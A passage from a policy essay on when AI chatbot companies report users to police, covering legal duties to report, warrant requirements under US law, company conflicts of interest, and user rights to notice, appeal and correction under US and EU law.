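The courts may create a duty to report before Parliament does. Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI, and in July British Columbia announced that it intended to take legal action over the company's failure to report (Matabalan, 2026, *BC to pursue legal action against OpenAI*). If a judge found that OpenAI owed the victims reasonable care once it had flagged the account, other companies would have to treat not reporting as a legal risk, at least in Canada.

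British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June when the company didn't comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behavior, not the decision against a referral. Still, outsiders can't judge that decision properly without seeing what OpenAI's staff saw, and the dispute adds to the complaint that the company wants to judge its own conduct.

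### Would a duty produce too many reports?

If the law punishes a company only for staying silent, the company will report people it doesn't believe are dangerous. Suppose a report costs $1,000 in staff time, silence before an attack costs $100 million in damages, and a mistaken report carries no penalty. The company then saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking exceeds one in 100,000. At that threshold, it would report roughly 100,000 people to the police for each one who goes on to attack. These figures are invented, but any large penalty for silence has a similar effect if mistaken reports carry none. Banks have the same problem with suspicious transactions, and some report doubtful ones mainly to protect themselves.

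The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a similar argument about the Canadian bill, warning that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will give AI companies "every incentive to avoid non-compliance". The bill wouldn't directly fine anyone for failing to call the police, so the worry applies more strongly to the lawsuits and to any new criminal offense for not reporting threats. But a company unsure what the regulator will consider adequate may well report more people to be safe.

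Supporters can reply that the present incentives are lopsided too, since a company that stays silent normally faces no penalty for the harm victims suffer. OpenAI also loosened its reporting criteria after Tumbler Ridge, though no law required it to. Bad publicity can cause over-reporting as well, and unlike a statute, it doesn't define what the company should have done.

A well-written duty to report could avoid much of the problem by punishing carelessness instead of wrong guesses. C-34 already contains a due diligence defense, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), and a reporting law could also protect companies that had taken proper care. If two trained reviewers had followed a published procedure and concluded that Nora was venting, the company wouldn't be liable even if she later attacked Paul. The law could also penalize reckless reports, so that companies risked a penalty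 for those as well as for carelessly failing to report. Police could tell the regulator how many reports involved a real danger, which would expose a company that passed on everything it flagged.

Even with these fixes, a reporting duty that begins when a company notices a threat gives it a reason to scan less, as with child abuse reports, and C-34 doesn't require companies to search for harmful content. That gap is harder to close. Lawmakers could require every chatbot company to scan for threats, but then the state would be ordering companies to search every user's private conversations.

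## The case for requiring a court order

Civil liberties groups object to state-ordered searches of everyone's conversations, and many also want a judge, rather than companies alone, to decide what police may read. EFF (2025) compares chat logs to handwritten diaries and sums up the rule as "get a warrant". It cites prompts that people might never show anyone, such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship". US search law already has an exception for emergencies, which on this view should stay narrow.

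### What a judge would check

To get a warrant for Nora's chats, an officer would have to show probable cause, roughly a fair chance that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant would also have to describe what police may look for, so a judge could limit them to what she wrote about Paul. Unlike a provider, the judge has no reason to fear a lawsuit or bad press if Nora turns out to be dangerous.

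EFF asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands for user data in court, to warn users before complying with a legal demand, and to publish how many demands they receive. It credits OpenAI with explicitly acknowledging the warrant requirement and says Anthropic "could stand to be more precise".

All three promises cover only government demands, but the reasoning behind them extends to referrals. If OpenAI can send Nora's messages to the police on its own judgment, the warrant requirement protects her only when OpenAI chooses not to volunteer them. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that companies make these decisions largely in private and disclose almost nothing about their criteria or error rates.

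### Whether the Constitution protects chats at all

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but for decades it gave little protection to information people had handed to a company. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. On a broad reading of that rule, known as the third-party doctrine, Nora lost constitutional protection for her messages when she sent them.

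The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court found that people don't really share such records voluntarily, because a phone creates them automatically and is hard to live without in modern life. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended *Carpenter*'s protection to location data that police get through a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a given place at a given time. The vote was six to three, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026).

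*Chatrie* helps Nora more than *Carpenter* does. Typing a message is a deliberate act, so a prosecutor could distinguish it from the automatic records in *Carpenter*. But Chatrie, a bank robber, had also made a choice, because users had to opt in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share their information with third parties in this sense "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Using a chatbot is arguably one of those ordinary things now, and a month of conversations can reveal more than a few hours of location data.

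When the Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* in May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. Before the *Chatrie* ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that it wouldn't settle the question for AI, because many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly.

Even a warrant may protect people poorly if investigators haven't identified a suspect. In 2025 federal investigators were looking for a man in a child exploitation case and knew only his online username. He had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt, the Congressional Research Service reports.

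Probably only one person typed that prompt, but many people have typed "I could kill him", and a similar warrant for all of them would include Nora. Pfefferkorn warns that a company able to find one account this way could presumably produce a list of accounts. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

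### When a company's search counts as the state's

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so a private company can search its own users' chats without violating it. If the company then shows police what it found, the police can generally look at the same material without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. The Supreme Court said federal agents could repeat the employees' search, but any significant step beyond it needed its own justification.

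Much therefore depends on what the company's staff or software examined. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email with a known image of child sexual abuse. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, the clearing house for such reports. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a government entity or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst had gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email and the other three images. Ackerman's conviction still survived a later appeal, because the court found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

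In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four images that its software had matched, without any employee opening them first. An officer opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain search warrants. A federal appeals court held that he had learned more by opening them than he knew from Google's match, and it threw out the federal conviction. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files, reasoning that a match makes the contents virtually certain.

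A threat report usually avoids this problem because a reviewer reads the messages before anyone calls the police. But suppose OpenAI attached a year of Nora's chats that only a classifier had scored. Under *Wilson*, police would probably need a warrant to open them, assuming the Fourth Amendment protects chats. A score of 0.81 for threats reveals much less than a match with a known picture, so the argument for a warrant is stronger here than it was in *Wilson*.

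A private search can also become the government's if the government orders it. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads, including private ones, to test their crews' blood and urine after serious accidents. The Supreme Court treated these tests as government searches because the law compelled the railroads to conduct them. The rules permitted some other tests without requiring them, but the Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to those too because the government had encouraged them so strongly.

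US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material but doesn't require them to look for it. That distinction matters because courts have generally upheld the reporting law on the ground that the companies' searches are private, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

A US law that ordered chatbot companies to scan for threats would remove that defense. The government could still argue that the scans were reasonable, since the Court upheld the railroad tests as a safety measure. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's program of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving positive results to police. A scan that exists to produce police reports looks more like the hospital's program.

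A law that makes scanning compulsory could seriously damage prosecutions. If a scan led police to someone with a rifle and a written plan, the defense could ask the court to exclude the chat, the rifle and the plan. Exclusion would most help the people whom the scan had correctly identified as dangerous. Courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute nobody had yet struck down, so the first cases might survive, but later ones might not.

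The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) quotes a broader version of this warning. The head of Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports as banks do. Yahoo's security chief, Zadig, answered that a duty to do police work might make companies "de facto government agents" and turn the investigations they already conduct into unconstitutional searches.

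The child abuse law suggests that Zadig's warning goes too far if the duty covers only what a company happens to find. The warning is more convincing if the penalties for missing a threat are so high that no company would dare stop scanning, because a court might then doubt that the company had a real choice. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over what companies must report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

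### The San Francisco case

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and published the story on September 4, as Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts. (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* puts the call a year earlier, but Brinsa's chronology is more detailed.)

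Anthropic told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them the messages. Boguslaw, who investigated the company's security work for The American Prospect, writes that it refused and cited internal policy. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. When the story appeared, he had not been arrested or charged. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Standard, "This is our safeguards process working as intended."

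Anthropic's warning to police about a possible danger summarized the conversation and so had already exposed the user, which weakens the civil liberties defense of its decision to withhold the transcript unless they got a warrant. Federal law counts information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication as part of its contents, and Anthropic had told police the most damaging part. The officers then had an accusation of planned mass murder and no way to check it against the transcript, which was the user's best evidence if he was obviously joking.

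A judge would have asked for the messages. The company's summary was so alarming that an officer might have got a warrant with it alone, but the officer would then have had to read the conversation before taking the case further.

Anthropic doesn't always withhold messages. After a man in South Korea threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude, the company gave his messages and user data to the FBI, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. Either Anthropic changed its policy after August, or it treats the FBI differently from a city police department.

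### When the company is the alleged target

Anyone who receives a death threat can call the police, and Anthropic had reason to take this one seriously. Brinsa reports that a few days later, security guards in the company's lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. The legal exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property might also cover a threat against its staff.

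Still, Anthropic had several roles in the San Francisco case. Its software or staff found the messages, its staff judged how dangerous the user was, and its own people were the alleged targets. It then chose what the police would see. Even a well-meaning reviewer will probably give a user less benefit of the doubt when colleagues may be in danger. Eric Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, partly sympathized with Anthropic in comments to the Standard, because a company that stays silent could face heavy liability if a crime follows. He also warned that as AI companies "become more hated", they come under more pressure to report people they know police shouldn't be targeting.

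Boguslaw adds a reason for critics of the industry in particular to worry. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior" through a "person-of-interest process", and its security staff were already watching several people involved in incidents it reported to police. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic didn't respond to the Prospect's questions.

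A company that monitors protests for its own protection and also holds millions of private conversations should keep the monitoring separate from the conversations. Boguslaw's article doesn't show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists, but outsiders can't currently check whether it keeps the two separate. An activist who makes a dark joke to Claude about Amodei has more reason to worry than one who makes the same joke about a senator, because Amodei runs the company that holds the conversation.

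Police can have the same conflict. In the Florida case that led to a felony charge, the woman had told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. The deputies who acted on the report from Anthropic's reviewers worked for the office she had threatened. If police needed a judge's approval before acting, someone neutral would make that decision.

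A company could reduce its conflict of interest by sending any threat against itself to an outside reviewer, and by giving police the surrounding conversation whenever it reports such a threat. It could also keep its security staff out of the decision to report, although they would still need to be told about the danger.

### Whether judges are too slow

A warrant obtained after a shooting comes too late to help the victims. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, rejects the idea that therapist-style confidentiality should necessarily protect chats when harm is pending, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). Police also can't apply for a warrant about a threat they don't know exists, so someone at the company has to tell them first.

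Judges can act quickly once police do know. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had signed warrants and emailed them back in less than 15 minutes. Anthropic took more than three and a half days to report the man in San Francisco. Some of that time may have passed before anyone read his messages, but waiting for a judge would have added little to the delay.

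Weak evidence may be a bigger obstacle to getting a court order than lack of time. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter eight months before her attack, which left ample time to go to court. But if her chats read like fiction, a judge might well have found no probable cause, because writing about an imaginary shooting normally isn't a crime. Under a strict warrant rule, the police could therefore still have been told nothing. People who favor the rule have to accept that some future attackers will go unreported, in order to keep police away from the far larger number of people who write about violence and never commit any.

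Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, doubts that more reports would help much. He told the Times that police can do little with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable".

### Reporting first and asking a judge afterward

A compromise would let companies report emergencies at once and have a judge review each report within days. Federal wiretap law similarly lets agents start listening without an order in some emergencies if they apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop, and they can't use what they heard as evidence.

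California has a similar rule for electronic data. State and local police who obtain messages in an emergency have three court days to ask a judge for approval. If the judge finds there was no emergency, police must destroy the messages and notify the person. When a provider volunteers messages, police must destroy them within 90 days unless an exception applies, such as a court order to keep them. These rules don't bind the FBI, which receives at least some of the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic.

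Suppose OpenAI reports Nora to the police on a Monday and officers knock on her door that evening. On Thursday a judge reads the complaint letter, finds there was no emergency and orders the police to destroy their copy of what OpenAI sent, a remedy OpenAI doesn't promise for police reports in its own appeals process. But the order can't undo the visit or what her neighbors concluded from it.

The San Francisco case shows a gap in this design. Police had no messages to show a judge, so the company would have to send the full conversation to the court. The judge would also need a stricter test than the federal disclosure law, which requires only that the provider honestly believed there was an emergency, a standard nearly every report would meet. A better test would be whether a careful reviewer who had read the whole conversation would have seen a serious and immediate danger.

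Judges would normally hear only from the police, and they reject very few wiretap applications. A court could appoint a lawyer to argue the user's side. The workload looks manageable for now, since OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026 averaged between two and three a day worldwide. Reports that cross borders are harder, because an American judge can't order police in Seoul to destroy anything.

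The Social Science Research Council summarizes a proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy that tries to limit what companies report. Companies would have to publish and follow a policy on escalating violent conversations. After human review, they would refer "credible, specific, and imminent threats of serious violence" to the authorities, but they would have no general duty to monitor. Because threats must be "specific," Nora's case would probably not reach the police unless her other chats revealed a plan. The same requirement might also have prevented a referral of the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The summary doesn't mention a judge, but judicial review within three days could be added without changing the rest of the proposal.

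## The case for notice, reasons and appeal

A judge who reviews companies' reports to the police can't help most of the people AI companies penalize, because their cases never reach the police. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's known police referrals number in the hundreds. Some people therefore accept that companies scan conversations on a different condition, that anyone a company acts against can find out, learn why, and get the decision changed if it is wrong. No AI Lockout, an anonymous user campaign, asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back".

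Husovec (2024) argues in *Fair Moderation Process* that users shouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill for notice, reasons and appeal. A powerful firm that writes its own rules can't stay impartial when it interprets them, especially if the outcome affects its business. Appeals can also help the company, since each successful one may reveal a harmless message that its software wrongly flagged.

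### A test from a disability case

In 1972 a state agency told George Eldridge, who had received federal disability benefits since 1968, that he no longer seemed to be disabled. It gave its reasons and let him reply in writing. He disputed them, lost his benefits and sued, arguing that he should have had an in-person hearing before losing them. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and courts still use the test from that case to decide how much process the government owes someone.

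The Court weighed three things: Eldridge's stake in the decision; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an added safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. AI companies generally owe users no constitutional due process, so the test is only an ethical guide here. It must also account for the danger to someone like Paul if a safeguard delays a justified warning.

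Eldridge lost largely because his case depended on doctors' reports, which a person can answer by letter. He could also see his file, and he would get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, partly because those cases often depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Nora's case is closer to the welfare cases, because it depends on whether she meant "I could kill him".

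Suppose a second look at a ban takes ten minutes, costs the company $5 and lowers the chance of a wrongful ban from 5% to 3%. The company then pays $250 for each mistake it prevents. That is cheap if the user is a freelancer who would lose a week's work, but expensive if the user signed up yesterday and can switch to another chatbot in a minute. The company can't easily tell these users apart, but the users know what they stand to lose, so it makes sense to review bans when users ask.

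The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that this kind of calculation leaves out the dignity of being heard. Even if Nora's explanation would change nothing, she might reasonably resent a company that called her dangerous without first asking her to explain. The calculation is therefore best treated as setting the minimum process that users are owed.

### Warnings, bans and police reports

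A warning does Nora little harm on the day she gets it, though it can lead to a harsher penalty next time. In 2024 OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. Holding a hearing before every warning would take far more work than it was worth. It would take very little work to quote the message, name the rule and give her a box for a reply that stays with the warning. Nora can easily explain "I could kill him" if she knows that message triggered the warning.

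Some bans are trivial, but others can lock people out of months of work. Anthropic can restore an account, much as the government could pay Eldridge the benefits it had withheld, but it can't undo a missed deadline. If a user is collecting instructions for a poison, the company should ban first and hear the appeal afterward. Otherwise it could warn first, or ban and promise a review within days by someone who didn't make the original decision. If each review took ten minutes, Anthropic would need roughly 75 full-time reviewers to handle the 398,000 appeals it received in the first half of 2026, and more than 2,000 to check all 11.4 million bans.

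Nora has the most to lose when the company reports her to police, and the company can't take back an officer's visit. By the logic of *Mathews*, she should get the most protection beforehand, but if she really is dangerous, telling her in advance could get Paul killed. The Court also considered substitute safeguards, and some are possible here. The company could assign a second reviewer to argue that she is harmless, send police the whole conversation, and tell her about the report later.

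### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users and reassess penalties, so it promises neither notice nor review. Users appeal by email or through customer support. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said that it "generally" offered an appeal to users whose accounts it had terminated, and that a human agent reviewed these appeals. In the May 2026 version of its rules, OpenAI doesn't mention a human agent for appeals, and it warns that misuse of the complaints process may lead to action. The warning is apparently aimed at people who file baseless reports, but it could discourage a nervous user from appealing.

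A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate. Users contest warnings by email. If Anthropic has paused an organization over unusual activity, its members can click a button to request a review.

This route is clearer than OpenAI's, but appeals go to the same team that runs enforcement, and the instructions include no guarantee of a different reviewer, a deadline or reasons for the outcome. They also include a notice that replies are currently slower than normal.

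Banned users can also export their data from Claude, which can be important evidence in an appeal. Nora, for example, could point to the complaint letter that contained her threat. However, Anthropic may restrict what users can export depending on the violation, so some could lose access to the messages they need to defend themselves.

A user who can't resolve a complaint with OpenAI can begin a formal dispute. Under its *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, OpenAI asks users to submit a form first, and if that doesn't settle the matter within 60 days, either side can start arbitration. Users can opt out of mandatory arbitration. In arbitration or in court, Nora would still have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, which is hard when OpenAI said only that it "may" do something.

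### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals. The last two columns are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
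| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Hardly any banned users appeal, so the last column is not an error rate and doesn't show that Anthropic gets about one ban in ten wrong, up from one in thirty.

The number of bans overturned on appeal doesn't show how many bans were mistaken. A company could ban 1,000 users, four of them by mistake. If all four appeal and win, while 31 users who did break the rules appeal and lose, the company would publish figures of 35 appeals and four overturned bans. It would publish the same figures if 200 of the bans were mistakes but most of the wrongly banned users moved to another chatbot instead of appealing, and only four of the 35 people who did appeal won. The error rate is 0.4% in the first case and 20% in the second. Anthropic's figures for early 2026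 have almost exactly these proportions of bans, appeals and overturned bans.

A failed appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right, because the company is reviewing its own decision. A successful appeal may reflect leniency or new information rather than a mistake in the original decision.

Anthropic also bans accounts for different reasons, which it lists as repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. A successful appeal by someone who proves that they live in a supported country isn't evidence of how well the software recognizes threats. Anthropic doesn't break down its totals by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 42,000 overturned bans involved dangerous conversations.

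Comparisons over time are also unreliable. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic described bans only for violations of its usage policy. Its report for late 2025 also covered violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic does not explain the nearly eightfold rise in bans that followed. The share of successful appeals may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more generous, or because it began banning people for reasons that are easier to disprove. Even so, it restored about 230 accounts a day on appeal, and those users would otherwise have stayed locked out.

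The two sides in *Mathews* similarly disagreed about the share of decisions reversed, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted. The Court said that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness. Anthropic could provide a better measure by having outsiders check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the results for each type of violation.

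Social media companies reverse a far larger share of their contested decisions. Users in the EU challenged 165 million decisions over two years and got 30% overturned, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Many of those cases may concern single posts, which are simpler to judge than a whole account.

### What European law gives users

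European law turns some of these ideas into rights. The table shows what they could offer Nora if she lived in the EU.

| Right | Who must provide it | What Nora could get | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of reasons (Digital Services Act, Article 17) | Hosting services | The facts and the rule behind a ban, and whether software was involved | Doesn't cover dismissed flags or police reports |
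| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms, except small firms | A free complaint for at least six months, with a reasoned answer | May not cover private chats |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms, except small firms | An independent opinion | The company can reject the opinion |
| Access to data (GDPR, Article 15) | Any company that controls her data | A copy of her messages, scores and reviewers' notes | Exceptions for other people's rights and police investigations |
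| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Any company that controls her data | A person who hears her side | Only decisions by software alone that have serious effects |

Article 17 requires the company to give its reasons by the day the restriction begins and to make them specific enough for the user to challenge it, according to the text in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*. An email that mentions only a "policy violation" wouldn't meet that standard. Husovec lists three exceptions: commercial spam, users whose contact details the company doesn't have, and certain orders from authorities, which can delay or limit the explanation.

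Article 17 applies only to a closed list of restrictions on content, payments, services and accounts. A warning isn't on the list, although OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* counts warnings as suspensions of service, possibly because the official form had no better category. A police report isn't on the list either, and Husovec notes that the right to an internal complaint doesn't extend to decisions about disclosing user data. Article 18 can require a company to report Nora to the police, but Articles 17 and 20 give her no way to contest the report.

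Lawyers also disagree about which parts of a chatbot these rules cover. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts at their request. On that view, Article 17 would entitle Nora to reasons for a ban. But the rights to complain and to go to an outside body apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse think only ChatGPT's public custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users build and publish) meet that definition. They exclude shared chats because other people can't find them without the link. They cite other scholars who doubt that a generative model is a hosting service at all, since the model produces the text.

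The companies' own reports don't settle the question. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't list the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT itself, but says users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to carry out risk assessments and undergo independent audits, among other things. The designation won't give banned users a new right of appeal, and whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately is still open.

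Even if Nora has a right to complain, a person may not read her complaint. The act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids software from making those decisions alone, according to Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*. Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that staff could meet this standard by overseeing the system, without examining every complaint.

### How outside review works in practice

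Outside dispute bodies are supposed to fix the problem of companies judging themselves. Husovec describes them as providing second opinions that companies can't easily ignore and must pay for if they lose. But the experience of social media users suggests that the process often fails before any review begins.

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, covers six social networks but no chatbots. Between June 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The center asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms supplied what it needed in fewer than 150 cases, and the center sided with the user in 35% of those. In some of the other cases, platforms said they couldn't find the post. When a platform sends nothing, the center may rule for the user by default, but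 the platform is free to ignore the ruling and keep the account suspended.

Platforms have a privacy argument against sharing user data. YouTube told Courthouse News that it wouldn't hand over user data without an agreement that respected privacy and complied with the GDPR. A chatbot company could make a stronger version of this argument, since videos are usually public and Nora's chat isn't. But nobody can judge her ban fairly without reading what she wrote, which is also a problem for any system that hides conversations from the company's own staff. The simplest solution is to ask Nora whether she wants an outside reviewer to see the complaint letter. If she does, the company shouldn't use her privacy as a reason to refuse.

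### Access to data and the Uber drivers

The GDPR applies whether or not a chatbot is a hosting service or a platform. Under Article 15, Nora can ask a chatbot company for a copy of her data, which should plausibly include a reviewer's opinion as well as her own words. In *Nowak v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam were the trainee's personal data. A reviewer's note reading "credible threat to a former colleague" seems at least as personal. If Nora requested her data periodically, she could even find a flag that a reviewer had dismissed.

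Article 22 generally forbids decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if a contract requires them, the law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million ($964 million) under these rules, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It says it never automated permanent removals and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of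 low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

Uber removed several drivers for alleged fraud without hearing their side. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. In April 2023 the court found that Uber hadn't shown these investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind its decisions so that they could check it.

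Uber drivers who lost their accounts lost an income. Losing a ChatGPT account probably isn't serious enough for Article 22 in most cases, though a programmer who works through Claude all day might persuade a court that losing access is. A police report would very likely be serious enough, but Article 22 wouldn't apply if OpenAI's trained reviewers really make the decision. A reviewer who has ten seconds per case and approves whatever the software flags would look a lot like Uber's team in Kraków.

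Since February 2026 the United Kingdom has allowed more decisions by software alone, but it still requires companies to inform people and let them contest the result, as VinciWorks' *A computer cut off their income* explains. The European Commission also proposed weakening Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among EU governments dropped the change.

### Telling dangerous people later

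A user who is notified that OpenAI has called the police may destroy evidence, move to another service or attack sooner. This risk applies mainly to police reports, since a banned user finds out at the next login anyway.

Wiretap law handles the problem by delaying notice. Federal agents can listen to a suspect's calls in secret for weeks. Within 90 days after the surveillance order ends, the judge must have a notice sent to the people named in the order. The notice must include the dates of the surveillance and whether agents intercepted anything. The judge can postpone it if agents show good cause, and decides whether to notify other people whose calls the agents overheard.

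AI companies could follow the same model. Ninety days after reporting Nora, OpenAI would tell her when it made the report, which agency received it and what information the company shared, unless police had persuaded a judge to extend the delay. With a few hundred reports a quarter, the cost would be small. If officers had already questioned her about her chats, there would usually be no reason to delay the notice.

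Giving reasons can also help people avoid detection. A user who learns that a message scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.8 knows that a small change may be enough to avoid a flag. But the company can quote the user's message and name the rule without revealing the score or the threshold.

Notice is harder to justify for flags that a reviewer dismisses. Emailing users every time a reviewer opened and closed a case would frighten many of them for no benefit, and someone planning an attack could use the emails to test which words attract attention. Listing old flags and their outcomes in the account settings after several months would avoid most of these problems. It would also give Nora a chance to object to a score that Anthropic might otherwise keep for years after deleting the text.

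### When the company withdraws a flag

Suppose OpenAI reports Nora to the police in December, tells her about the report in March and accepts in April that she was venting. It restores her account, but the police still have a report that describes her as a danger to Paul. Someone has to tell them that the company has changed its mind, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's appeal rules assign that job to anyone. The Stored Communications Act, which permits emergency reports, doesn't require a correction either.

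Under US law, if a credit bureau deletes a wrong entry, the consumer can have the bureau notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years for employers. Correcting a mistaken report that someone planned a killing seems at least as important as correcting a mistaken record of an unpaid bill.

Article 19 of the GDPR comes closer, because it requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks who the recipients are, the company must tell them. However, the GDPR's definition of "recipient" leaves out public authorities that receive data as part of a particular inquiry. If police had asked for Nora's chats during an investigation, OpenAI might have no duty to send them a correction. If OpenAI reported her before any inquiry existed,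 she could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply.

A correction also has to reach everyone who received the original report. OpenAI's report on the user in Brazil went through the FBI, so a correction that reached only the FBI would have left the Brazilian file unchanged. The company could ask each agency to forward the correction and confirm that it had done so. If OpenAI tells parents that it has deactivated their teenager's account over violence and later restores the account, it should also tell them that the first message was wrong.

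Police wouldn't have to close the case, because they may have evidence the company never saw. But an officer who looks up Nora's name two years later should find the withdrawal next to the accusation. For that to happen, the company has to record where it sends each report, and an employee has to check that record whenever an appeal succeeds.

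## The case for monitoring that hides content from staff

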